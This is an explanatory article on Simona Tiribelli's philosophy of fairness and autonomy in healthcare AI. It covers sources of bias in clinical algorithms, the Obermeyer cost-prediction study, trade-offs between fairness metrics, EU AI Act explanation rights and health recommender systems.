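# Simona Tiribelli on fairness, autonomy and ethics principles for AI in healthcare

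## Simona Tiribelli and the problem of bias in clinical algorithms

Simona Tiribelli is a moral philosopher at the University of Macerata, in Italy, who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence, much of it in healthcare. Tiribelli's *Curriculum Vitae* lists two philosophy degrees from Macerata and a 2021 doctorate with a dissertation on freedom of choice in an age of algorithms. The university's page on Tiribelli also lists a tenure-track post in ethics, a visiting position at New York University's school of public health and the directorship for AI and technology ethics at the Public Innovation Institute in the United States. The healthcare papers start in 2022. Tiribelli wrote some alone, including a 2023 article on autonomy in health recommender systems (software that suggests health information or behaviour based on a user's profile). Most have co-authors, often clinicians or engineers.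 Benedetta Giovanola, a colleague at Macerata, is first author of the paper on fairness. Lucia Migliorelli led one on monitoring preterm infants, Syed Shah one on skin cancer diagnosis and Maria Chiara Fiorentino one on fetal ultrasound.

### How bias gets into a clinical algorithm

A clinical algorithm is a program, now usually a machine-learning model, whose output informs decisions about patients' diagnosis, treatment or access to care. It might warn a hospital's emergency team that a patient is about to deteriorate, or select which patients get extra nursing support. Older programs followed handwritten if–then rules, whereas a machine-learning model derives its rule from past cases. Each case pairs a set of features (age, blood pressure, perhaps the text of doctors' notes) with a label, the answer the developers want the model to give, such as whether the patient went on to need intensive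 care. The developers then test the model on cases they kept back, and if it does well enough, the hospital can use it on new patients, for whom the answer isn't yet known.

Labels come from records of what clinicians diagnosed and what insurers paid for. If a protected group (people who share a trait, such as race or gender, on which the law commonly forbids unequal treatment) has received worse care for decades, a model trained on those records reflects that history. Checking the model on cases kept out of training offers little protection, because those cases reflect the same history.

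In *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018) drew up a glossary of the ways bias can arise in clinical algorithms. Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022) adopted it as a list of four sources of bias in *Beyond bias and discrimination*.

Bias can enter a clinical algorithm through the model's design, especially the choice of label. If clinicians in some region have systematically misdiagnosed depression in a protected group, a model that predicts the onset of depression from their diagnoses will repeat the mistake. Bias can also come from the training data. Melanoma may be harder to identify in a photograph of dark skin, so photographs of dark-skinned patients can give a skin cancer model less information. Collecting more photographs would help if the data set had too few of these patients, but it would help less if each photograph is less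 informative.

The other two sources lie outside the model, in how clinicians and patients respond to it. Clinicians who receive a run of false sepsis alarms for one group of patients may start to ignore alarms for that group, including the correct ones. They may also trust a model too much because they don't realise it is less accurate for some patients. People from a group with a history of medical exploitation may expect the model to work against them, and so withhold information or avoid clinics that use it. They then miss out on care, and as Giovanola and Tiribelli point out, the next data set will contain even less about them.

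(A warning about vocabulary: Rajkomar and colleagues use "automation bias" for clinicians' excessive trust in a model. Giovanola and Tiribelli use it in that sense too, but elsewhere in the same paper they apply it to the spread of social prejudice through training data.)

Most of the glossary's examples are hypothetical, and Rajkomar and colleagues present one of their two longer case studies as a thought experiment. A thoroughly documented case from a working system appeared a year later.

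### The program that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, had access to the inputs, predictions and objective of a commercial program in live use, which outside researchers rarely get. American health systems used the program to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people a year.

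At the hospital in the study, a risk score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the scheme automatically. A score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same offer of help. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

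The developers had left race out of the features, but the label could still explain the gap. The program used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's medical spending in the next year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. That is true on average, but Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to lower trust and discrimination in the clinic. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover was not the reason.

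The program forecast spending reasonably well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who tested it for racial bias against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have passed it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that researchers using conventional validity checks would have accepted cost as a reliable measure and approved the model.

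Two sets of figures show how much this mattered, and later accounts tend to confuse them. The more famous set comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group that qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is an estimate of the size of the gap, and no working model produced it.

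The other set of figures comes from three models that the researchers built themselves. They trained all three on the same hospital's data in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group, the patients first in line for help, when the label was total cost. Their share was 21.0% with avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7%, nearly double the first figure, with the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat less accurate at predicting spending, but the three otherwise performed about equally well.

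Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the scheme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. This is impressive for a change of one variable, but the result concerns rankings on stored records. The 2019 article describes the rollout of a better program as a goal. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, write that revising the algorithm "successfully addressed this disparity", a stronger claim than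 the original figures support.

### Three meanings of a fair model

Obermeyer and colleagues could show bias because they compared the health of patients with equal scores. Other comparisons can lead to different conclusions about bias. Rajkomar and colleagues group these comparisons under three ideas of distributive justice, which Giovanola and Tiribelli also use to organize their overview of the field.

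*Equal outcomes* means that patients in protected groups benefit from the model as much as other patients do. A stronger version also requires any existing gap in health to shrink. Rajkomar and colleagues consider equal outcomes the most important kind of fairness, but it is hard to know in advance whether a model will achieve them.

*Equal performance* means that the model is equally accurate for each group. Accuracy has several components here:

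- Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the model flags. If it is lower in one group, more of that group's ill members go unnoticed.
- Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the model correctly leaves alone. Low specificity means false alarms, and perhaps needless biopsies.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really are ill. If it is lower in one group, clinicians may learn to discount that group's alerts.

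*Equal allocation*, or demographic parity, means the model flags the same proportion of each group, whether or not the flags are correct. The proportions may first need adjusting for real differences in illness.

By the standard definition, a model satisfies equalised odds when its true-positive rate and false-positive rate are both equal across groups. This requires equal sensitivity and equal specificity, since the false-positive rate is 100% minus specificity. Giovanola and Tiribelli describe equalised odds as specificity alone, omitting the sensitivity requirement. The error does not affect their philosophical argument, but a developer who followed their definition could approve a model that misses far more ill people in one group than in another.

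### Why the measures conflict

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with 200 ill in group A and 100 in group B. A test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds exactly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 200 | 100 |
| Ill people the test flags | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy people the test flags | 80 | 90 |
| Total flagged | 240 | 170 |
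| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |

The test flags ill people at the same rate in both groups, and the same is true of healthy people. But a flag is correct two times out of three in group A and less than half the time in group B. Allocation also differs, because the test flags 24% of group A and 17% of group B.

The cause is the difference in how common the illness is. If *p* is the share of a group that is ill, then

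positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

With sensitivity and specificity fixed, the predictive value falls as *p* falls. There are simply more healthy people around to set off false alarms.

Suppose the developers try to repair this by raising the test's predictive value in group B to 67% as well, while keeping sensitivity at 80%. They must then cut the false alarms in group B from 90 to 40. The false-positive rate is now 4.4% in group B and 10% in group A, so the test no longer satisfies equalised odds. It also flags only 120 people in group B, which widens the gap in allocation. Suppose instead that they equalise allocation by flagging 240 people in each group. Only 100 people in group B are ill, so even a test that caught all of them would flag 140 healthy people, and its predictive value in that group could not exceed 42%.

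This conflict became famous outside medicine when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, gave false high-risk ratings to Black defendants more often than to white ones. The score's makers replied that a given rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were correct. A model can meet both standards only if it makes no errors or if the condition it predicts is equally common in both groups, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*. Rajkomar and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in saying that no model can meet both, though clinicians can seldom count on either exception.

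Somebody therefore has to choose, and the right choice varies with the case. Rajkomar and colleagues give the example of a model that decides which patients with chest pain should go straight to a cardiac catheterisation team. If doctors used to send too few African American women for the procedure, the historical labels are wrong, and requiring equal accuracy against those labels would preserve the error. Equal allocation might then be the better aim, though it risks more unnecessary call-outs. A hospital can calculate the drawbacks of each option, but it still has to judge which to accept.

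### From measures to principles

Medicine has four classic principles for such choices: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's own decisions) and justice. A developer can, for example, achieve equalised odds by making a model less accurate for the group it used to serve best, but Rajkomar and colleagues object that this undermines beneficence. It makes the groups more equal by leaving some patients worse off, and may help nobody.

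Guidelines for AI adopted these principles and added others. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health has six principles. It keeps autonomy, while well-being and safety roughly correspond to beneficence and non-maleficence, and inclusiveness and equity roughly correspond to justice. It adds transparency, responsibility and sustainability, which reflect worries about software that nobody can inspect or take responsibility for. Fairness belongs to justice in this scheme. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* treats it as the requirement that traits such as gender or ethnic origin should not influence whether people get what is due to them.

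Researchers cite the principles far more often than they apply them. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 673 papers on AI in hospitals published by the end of 2023. Nearly half discussed equity in depth and 42% discussed autonomy. But only 44 of the papers developed an application, and these rarely turned the principles into anything a developer could act on. None of the applications had reached routine clinical use.

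Research on fairness is more technical but almost as remote from clinical practice. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 studies from a search that ended in September 2024. All of them used retrospective data, and two-thirds used only public data sets. Race or ethnicity appeared in 56% of the studies and gender or sex in 52%, while other possible grounds of bias appeared much less often. Some specialties had nearly no research on fairness. An earlier review had counted about 200 studies of AI in oral health, but Liu and colleagues found only one on fairness in that field. Clinicians took an active part in only 33 of the 467 studies.

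Statistical measures of fairness dominate this literature. About 93% of the studies defined fairness as a comparison between groups, most often of model performance, while 4% examined whether a model treats similar individuals alike. Giovanola and Tiribelli had already objected to the framing behind such work in 2022, arguing that fairness requires more than the absence of bias.

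## Why fairness requires more than removing bias

According to Giovanola and Tiribelli, researchers writing about clinical algorithms take fairness to mean non-discrimination, and non-discrimination to mean the absence of bias. To make a model fair, developers then look for bias, remove what they find, and check that groups get equal shares of whatever the model is used to distribute. Giovanola and Tiribelli reject both definitions. They argue that a model can still do harm after these steps, and that even a perfect distribution would leave out part of what fairness requires.

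### Neutral inputs can still do harm

Giovanola and Tiribelli argue against the simplest fix for bias in medical AI, which is to delete sensitive attributes, the recorded traits (race, gender, age) that mark membership of a protected group. Some drugs work differently in men and women, so a model without access to gender can become less accurate. Auditors also need these attributes to check how a model treats each group. And deleting them may not remove the bias, since the cost-predicting program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was biased without using race.

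Their main example is a smoker whose American health insurer uses a model without sensitive attributes to set premiums and decide who gets into subsidised care programmes. The model treats smoking as a choice that leads to higher bills, so it may raise her premium or put her at the bottom of a waiting list, as someone with a weaker claim to help. In the United States, smoking is especially common among people who live in harsh conditions and already struggle to get care, so the model makes their position worse even though smoking looks like a neutral input.

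The smoker is hypothetical, but Heinrichs's *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* describes a real program with a similar flaw. NarxCare, an American tool for detecting prescription drug misuse, flagged people who saw several doctors, travelled a long way or paid in cash. Clinicians began to consult it before prescribing painkillers. This disadvantaged patients including those who lived far from a specialist, needed more than one, or could not afford insurance.

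These cases are a strong objection to deleting attributes but a weaker one to statistical parity, and Giovanola and Tiribelli tend to treat the two as the same approach. As Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk (2024) point out in *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies*, a developer who wants equal results across groups has to know who belongs to which group. An auditor with data on income could catch the smoker problem. A defender of the usual framing could also call smoking a proxy for poverty and add it to the list of biases, since Giovanola and Tiribelli already describe "bias by proxy". So the smoker case shows only that developers need a broad idea of bias. Giovanola and Tiribelli have to explain what makes discrimination wrong to show that fairness requires more than the absence of bias, however broadly defined.

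### From disrespect to three components of fairness

Some unequal treatment is harmless, such as when a fire service chooses recruits for their physical fitness. Following the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, Giovanola and Tiribelli hold that discrimination is wrong when it fails to respond properly to someone's standing as a person. Such discrimination denies people the attitude that Stephen Darwall, in 1977, called recognition respect. Everyone has an equal claim to this respect by being a person, whereas Darwall's "appraisal respect" is esteem for someone's character and varies with merit.

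If discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful, its effects go beyond who gets what. It can make an unfair distribution look legitimate, and it can also produce a society in which people no longer see one another as equals. Correcting the distribution would not by itself make people see one another as equals again.

Giovanola and Tiribelli conclude that fairness has a socio-relational side as well as a distributive one. A dispute among egalitarians helps to separate the two. Luck egalitarians hold that a fair society compensates people for brute luck, such as an inherited disease, but not for the results of risks they knowingly took. Elizabeth Anderson and other critics reply that this view abandons "negligent victims" and marks them as less valuable citizens. The smoker is nearly a typical example, although Giovanola and Tiribelli don't return to her here. An insurer that puts her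 last because she chose to smoke denies her a place in a programme and also treats her as deserving less concern.

Two of Giovanola and Tiribelli's three components of fairness cover distribution, and both come from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Fair equality of opportunity means that social position should not determine people's real chances, which requires more than the absence of formal barriers. For example, a clinic that accepts everyone but takes bookings only through a website is formally open to a patient without internet access, but she has no real chance of an appointment. The difference principle adds that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. Giovanola and Tiribelli paraphrase it more loosely, as a ban on arrangements that discriminate against the worst off, but their design proposals follow the stronger version.

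The third component is Rainer Forst's right to justification, the idea that people may demand adequate reasons for the relations and decisions they are subject to. For Forst this is a matter of power, of "who decides what". A patient may have received her fair share of care and still have a complaint if nobody will tell her how the hospital reached its decision. This requirement goes beyond removing bias, because a model could satisfy every statistical measure of fairness and still leave all its patients, in every group, without an explanation.

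Equal respect supports all three components, but Giovanola and Tiribelli think it is too abstract by itself. They turn to Robert Noggle, who argued in 1999 that a person is also a particular individual, with her own attachments, goals and commitments. Respecting particular individuals means respecting these things, including what Bernard Williams called ground projects, the commitments that give a person's life its meaning. The same opportunity can be worth a great deal to one patient and almost nothing to another, depending on their circumstances and what they are trying to do with their lives.

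Equal respect can conflict with respect for particular individuals. Ian Carter, whom Giovanola and Tiribelli also cite, interprets equal respect as treating people as "opaque", which means declining to look into their merits and failings, but respecting people as particular individuals requires looking. A hospital that wants to show both kinds of respect has to learn about its patients without sorting them into types they would reject. Much of the practical part of the paper deals with this difficulty.

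### What a fair clinical algorithm would do

Giovanola and Tiribelli want developers to keep sensitive attributes and use them to identify who might need a compensatory tool, meaning extra help or resources for people who start at a disadvantage. They would also add attributes to the list, such as mental health problems. Separate auditing programs would look for harmful biases and correct them.

Patients should normally receive the help only if they explicitly request it. Membership of a protected group doesn't prove that someone needs help or wants the label, and Giovanola and Tiribelli consider it disrespectful either to ignore a need or to presume one. However, in one sentence they also allow the system to offer help when it has "properly recognised" the person, and they suggest semi-structured interviews, kept out of any profiling, as another option.

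Patients should also learn what profile the system has assigned to them, what information went into it and which correlations led to the result. They can then contest the outcome and ask for changes. Giovanola and Tiribelli expect designers to make a model intelligible, which doesn't require full transparency or giving away a company's intellectual property. Policymakers must judge whether an algorithm is the best option at all, support patients who contest a result, and prohibit an algorithm when a person's request for justification cannot be met.

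The prohibition is the most radical proposal in the paper. Tiribelli omits it from her 2023 summary of Giovanola and Tiribelli, where she mentions only social support for people whose requests go unanswered. How much it would ban depends on what counts as an answer. If a list of inputs and correlations is enough, many models could be allowed. But such a list explains a decision without necessarily justifying it. An insurer can truthfully tell the smoker that smokers cost more, and she can reply that this is no reason to put her last. Forst's right entitles her to a reason she could accept as an equal. The design proposals ensure that she gets an explanation but leave the justification to the appeal.

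A hypothetical patient shows the difference. She is 79 and has heart failure, and her hospital uses a model to select patients for a home-monitoring programme that only takes enrolments online. Giovanola and Tiribelli mention an older person in this position, but the figures here are invented.

Suppose the hospital follows a parity standard. The model meets this standard by selecting 100 of 1,000 patients over 75 and 100 of 1,000 younger ones. The hospital emails a link to everyone selected. Ninety of the younger patients complete the form, but only 50 of the older ones do. The 79-year-old gives up at the password stage. An audit of the model's selections would find nothing wrong, because the barrier comes after selection. An audit of outcomes would find the gap, but it would not show the hospital how to help the 79-year-old.

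Under Giovanola and Tiribelli's proposals, the system has her age and can use it as a reason to offer help. It notifies her that it has profiled her as an older patient at high risk of readmission, explains which records led to this, and lists the help on offer, perhaps enrolment by telephone or a visit from a nurse. She joins the programme by telephone. A retired programmer of the same age ignores the offer, fills in the form and corrects any errors in the profile. If the system had rejected either of them, they could have asked why and appealed.

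This is clearly better for her, though most of the improvement comes from the telephone call. A hospital could offer telephone enrolment to every patient without recording anyone's age or using a model to predict who needs it. Sensitive attributes become useful when help is scarce, for instance when the hospital has only one nurse to send out and must decide whom to visit first.

### Biases as signals

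In a later chapter, *Toward Healthcare (Social) Justice*, Tiribelli (2025) argues that developers understand biases passively, as errors or bugs to remove, and should instead value them as signals of the social conditions that shape access to care and its results. The chapter focuses on gender and ethnic biases and draws on ethical theories of affirmative action to propose new compensatory measures in the design of healthcare AI.

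A developer who finds the bias in the cost-predicting program can change what it predicts, but that wouldn't remove the barriers behind Black patients' lower costs. Someone who treats the bias as a signal would also look into those barriers. The reference to affirmative action raises a difficulty, because affirmative action usually works through group membership, while the 2022 paper argues that group membership doesn't settle what an individual needs. A hospital that gave priority to a whole group would reach people who never ask, but it would also label some people who would object.

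In *Biased AI*, Shah, Tariq and colleagues (2025) separately argue for what they call positive bias. (The first author is Hurmat Ali Shah, not the Syed Shah of the skin cancer paper.) They propose introducing "purpose-driven bias" into healthcare AI to improve results for marginalised groups. Developers would analyse existing biases, collect more diverse data and fine-tune the model towards explicit fairness aims. Their proposal sounds like Tiribelli's, but they want to use bias as the corrective tool, whereas she treats existing bias as evidence about society, to which designers respond with compensation.

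In *Clinical Algorithms, Racism, and "Fairness" in Healthcare*, El-Azab and Nong (2023) argue that the push for fairness generally neglects racism and does little to repair the harm patients have suffered. They imagine clinical algorithms as a "reparative technology" that would help redress biomedical institutions' historical mistreatment of communities of colour. Giovanola and Tiribelli's compensatory tools respond to a person's present disadvantage, whatever its cause, so they would address some of this harm without determining who owes what for past wrongs.

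### Can Rawls's principles guide a single model?

Rawls wrote his principles for the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social institutions. The difference principle compares people's prospects over a whole life under different institutions. It was never a test for individual decisions, and a skin cancer classifier in one hospital is much narrower in scope than the institutions Rawls had in mind.

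Giovanola and Tiribelli don't answer this objection directly, but their text suggests a reply. They describe clinical algorithms as new determinants of health and as part of the technological structures "that shape society". This is plausible for a program that scores millions of patients and controls access to care, but much less so for the skin cancer classifier. Even the large program is only one part of a system that also includes insurance, taxes and hospitals, and Rawls's principles would apply to the system as a whole. Giovanola and Tiribelli come close to conceding this when they note that countries with stronger welfare states may handle questions of distribution through public policy, not through the businesses that provide care. The objection has less force against the right to justification, because Forst applies that right to relations between people at any scale, including between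 one patient and one clinic.

A developer can calculate whether a model satisfies equalised odds, but the 2022 paper gives no test for whether fair equality of opportunity has been achieved. Some technical work on bias does borrow from Rawls. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk list a minimax principle among its inspirations. This principle usually means choosing the model with the smallest error for the group it serves worst. A developer can calculate that error, but it measures only the model's accuracy, and the group with the highest error may not be the most disadvantaged in society.

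Heinrichs shows why the effects of good principles need to be measured. American kidney transplant policy once aimed to get the most years of healthy life from each organ. This seemingly fair aim did not mention race, but people of colour received fewer kidneys because most donors were white and tissue matching affects how long a transplant lasts. A later policy gave matching less weight, which narrowed the gap with some loss of total benefit. Heinrichs concludes that fair procedures for choosing principles must be combined with algorithmic tools that measure their real effects on different groups. The effects of compensatory tools also need to be measured. A hospital that introduced them could count who received an offer, who accepted and whose health improved, and it would need the statistical measures that Giovanola and Tiribelli find insufficient.

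### Who asks for help

The explicit-request rule protects patients from unwanted labels, but it also favours those who know what to ask for. Giovanola and Tiribelli's own survey of biases includes "agency bias", which arises when people in protected groups lack the resources, education or political influence to detect a problem and protest. Such patients are the least likely to request a compensatory tool or contest a profile. For example, the 79-year-old who gave up on the online form might never open the message that offers a telephone call.

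The paper also draws on Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, the wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. One form of it occurs when a group lacks shared concepts for describing its own experience. A patient in that position cannot easily ask for help, because she may not recognise her difficulty as something a hospital could help with. The semi-structured interviews and the promise of social support would reduce the problem, provided that the hospital approaches patients first. For help that carries little stigma, such as a telephone line or an interpreter, offering it to everyone by default looks better than waiting for requests. Waiting makes more sense when the help itself reveals something a patient might want to keep private, such as a mental health condition.

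### Race as an input

The advice to keep race in the model calls for caution, because using race as an input has caused problems before. Giovanola and Tiribelli cite a review by Vyas and colleagues (2020) on a heart failure score that wrongly rates Black patients as needing less care. The score is a simple points system, though they present its error as a flaw of machine learning. It estimates the risk of death in hospital and adds three points for any patient who isn't Black. A Black patient therefore appears to be at lower risk than a white patient with the same test results, and a doctor who relies on the score may give the Black patient less care.

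The heart failure score used race and the cost-predicting program did not, yet both put Black patients at a disadvantage. The fairness of a program therefore depends less on whether it uses race than on what it uses race for. The score uses race to adjust its estimate of how ill someone is, whereas Giovanola and Tiribelli propose using it to help identify people who may want extra support. Developers could separate these uses by leaving race out of the medical prediction and considering it only when deciding what help to offer, but Giovanola and Tiribelli don't ask for this. Without that separation, their advice to keep sensitive attributes could be used to defend the kind of score they criticise.

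Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk report that patients may prefer systems that ignore race and gender, while clinicians may consider these traits necessary for an accurate diagnosis. They warn that race is a poor substitute for genetic variation because using it can reinforce stereotypes and hide differences between individuals. A developer who wants to respect patients as individuals has reason to look for a more specific fact, such as a gene variant, a language barrier or the distance to a clinic, before using race.

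### The algorithm or the final decision

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, question whether fairness should be judged by looking at algorithms. Most clinical algorithms produce advice for a clinician, who then makes the diagnosis or recommends the treatment. Grote and Keeling argue that a patient has grounds to complain of unfairness only if the clinician's final decision is unfair.

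Grote and Keeling give the example of a model that predicts knee pain from X-rays. Doctors commonly grade the severity of knee arthritis on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in a white British population. That scale accounts for only a small part of the extra pain that Black and poorer patients in the United States report. Pierson and colleagues trained a model on a more diverse group, using the patients' own reports of pain, and it accounted for much more of the extra pain. Such a model might be more accurate for Black patients than for white ones. Grote and Keeling admit that this is speculative, but they assume it for the sake of argument and call such a model an "affirmative algorithm". It would fail a test of equal performance, but they would still allow clinicians to use it as long as the resulting diagnoses are fair.

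People can also make a fair prediction unfair. Grote and Keeling describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which online participants saw risk scores for criminal defendants and then gave their own estimates. The participants tended to adjust the risk upwards for Black defendants and downwards for white ones. Grote and Keeling know of no similar study in healthcare, but they find the same effect plausible there.

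Grote and Keeling's view conflicts with the right to justification, which for Giovanola and Tiribelli covers a model's inputs and process as well as its output. Suppose a model gives a patient a low priority because of an error in her records, and her doctor notices and overrules it. On Grote and Keeling's view she has no complaint, but on Giovanola and Tiribelli's she may still demand to know how the system profiled her. She has a practical reason to ask, because the error will still be there at her next appointment. Yet Grote and Keeling are right that a model is only part of what patients deal with. Hospitals also run telephone enrolment, interviews and appeals, and Giovanola and Tiribelli's account works better as a standard for the whole service than as a test of the algorithm inside it.

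### Explanation and sensitive data in EU law

European law now contains a limited version of both main proposals. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The right covers high-risk systems in Annex III, which include systems for pricing health insurance, so the smoker would have a claim if she lived in Europe. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that AI in medical devices is also high-risk, but it falls under Annex I, so a patient whose doctor relied on a diagnostic device would generally have no claim under this article.

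The timing weakens the right further. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I, so it is unclear how much a patient can claim before those dates. The Act also doesn't ban a system merely because nobody can justify its output to a patient.

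The same regulation widened the permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, the new Article 4a allows developers and users of AI systems to process such data exceptionally, when they cannot detect and correct bias in any other way. The data include ethnic origin and health, but not age or gender, and must be deleted once the bias has been corrected. This suits an audit, but a hospital would need another legal ground, such as the patient's explicit consent, to keep her ethnic origin on file in order to offer her compensatory tools.

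## Autonomy in health recommender systems and its link to fairness

Giovanola and Tiribelli want hospitals to respect a patient's own aims when they offer her help. Those aims matter even more when the help comes from software that she carries all day and that is designed to change how she eats, sleeps and moves. Tiribelli (2023) argues in *The AI Ethics Principle of Autonomy in Health Recommender Systems* that the industry behind this software has too narrow an idea of autonomy, and that this can make older people less active.

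### From profile to nudge

A health recommender system starts with a profile. The user enters part of it herself, such as her age, weight and goals. The rest comes from her behaviour, such as the steps her phone counts or the recipes she opens. The system then selects something to suggest, usually with one or more of these techniques:

- Content-based filtering picks items similar to those the user already liked. Someone who finished two yoga videos for beginners gets a third.
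- Collaborative filtering finds users with similar histories and suggests what they chose or rated highly.
- Knowledge-based filtering combines facts about the items with the user's needs and limits, for example by leaving out salty recipes for someone with high blood pressure.

The suggestion often comes with a nudge, a prompt that steers a choice without removing any options. It might be a reminder at noon or a badge for reaching a target. The system records whether the user followed the suggestion, updates her profile and starts again.

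Current health recommender products use machine learning less than the research literature suggests. Tiribelli and Calvaresi (2024) write in *Rethinking Health Recommender Systems for Active Aging* that health recommenders still run mainly on fixed rules, because the data are complex and sensitive and the advice can affect people's health.

### Why information is not enough

Companies say these systems put people in charge of their health. Tiribelli's example is Wave, an app promoted as a way for users to improve their health by taking control of it, tracking their symptoms and learning from AI-generated insights. On this view, better information makes people more autonomous by giving them more control. Tiribelli calls this informational self-determination. She finds the same idea in guidelines on AI ethics, which protect autonomy mainly by protecting privacy.

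Tiribelli makes some familiar criticisms, that a model can find patterns where none exist and that seemingly personal advice may come from a group profile the user never sees. Her main objection, which would apply even if the advice were accurate, is that recommendations tend to describe how an ideal healthy user behaves, because that behaviour recurs most often in the data. They leave out the religious, cultural and social commitments that determine what a particular person can and wants to do. The result is a "motivation gap". Some users ignore the advice. Others feel incapable of following it, or find that it conflicts with their convictions, and may become depressed or withdraw, which Tiribelli calls passive ageing.

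The paper offers no user data for this last step. Tiribelli cites Ho's *Are we ready for artificial intelligence health monitoring in elder care?* (2020) on older people who ignore recommendations or try to fool their devices. But a woman who tricks her step counter may be defending her independence rather than losing it. She may also have good reason to ignore the device, since Ho notes only limited evidence that home sensors help older people with daily life. The review *Evidence and User Considerations of Home Health Monitoring for Older Adults* gives Tiribelli some indirect support. Older people in the studies it covers were enthusiastic about devices that helped them do meaningful things independently, though some feared relying on them too much.

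### Authenticity and social recognition

Philosophers in the liberal tradition usually understand autonomy as self-government, or acting on motives one can examine and accept as one's own. Many add competency conditions, such as the ability to reason about a decision and freedom from debilitating illness or systematic self-deception. Tiribelli sets these conditions aside because they concern how people choose, not whether the options include anything they care about. The conditions also make it hard to regard people in physical or mental decline as autonomous, even though a man who can no longer manage his own medicines may still know that he wants to spend his mornings in the garden.

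Tiribelli keeps the authenticity conditions, which require that a person can endorse a choice on reflection and that the options include what they value most, such as their ground projects. The number of options doesn't matter, since forty diet plans are no use to someone whose religion forbids all of them.

Tiribelli adds social recognition conditions, which she takes from work on relational autonomy by philosophers such as Marina Oshana, Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth. The 2024 paper also cites a 2023 article in which Mhlambi and Tiribelli find a relational view in Ubuntu ethics. People learn what matters to them through their relationships and culture. To act on it, they need self-trust, self-esteem and self-respect, which other people can strengthen or weaken. A woman whose family keeps warning her that she will fall may give up walking to choir practice, even though she still wants to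 go and knows walking is good for her.

Tiribelli's design proposals follow from these conditions. A system should ask users what they value, either in free text or through a structured or semi-structured interview. It should then fit its health advice around those values, so that less meaningful targets, such as an 11 pm bedtime, don't interfere with them. It may inform users' meaningful preferences but should not try to reshape them. It should also connect users with people who share their values as well as their health goals. Tiribelli contrasts this with existing social features, which mostly enlist relatives, friends or care providers to pressure the user.

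### Five meals a day during Ramadan

Tiribelli mentions apps that recommend five meals and at least 10,000 steps a day, and observes that such systems usually ignore practices like Ramadan. A hypothetical user shows how this could happen. He is a retired teacher of 71 who fasts during Ramadan, so for a month he neither eats nor drinks between dawn and sunset. His app uses collaborative filtering to decide whether to suggest a plan with a midday snack. It compares him with three other users by age, weight and step count:

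| Other user | Similarity to him | Rating of the snack plan (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| A, who doesn't fast | 0.9 | 5 |
| B, who doesn't fast | 0.8 | 4 |
| C, who fasts | 0.3 | 1 |

A common way to predict his rating is to average the others' ratings, weighted by similarity:

(0.9 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 4.0.

The app therefore recommends the plan. The user whose opinion would have helped most has little influence, because the profile doesn't record fasting. If it did, the similarities might be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, and the predicted rating would fall to 2.3. A rule-based app could make the same mistake by prescribing five meals for everyone over 65.

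Three of the five daily meal reminders arrive during the fast, so he misses about 90 in the month. He also rests in the afternoons and falls short of 10,000 steps. His profile now describes someone who doesn't follow advice. Yet he had plenty of information and could have changed the settings at any time, so on the industry's view of autonomy, nothing has gone wrong.

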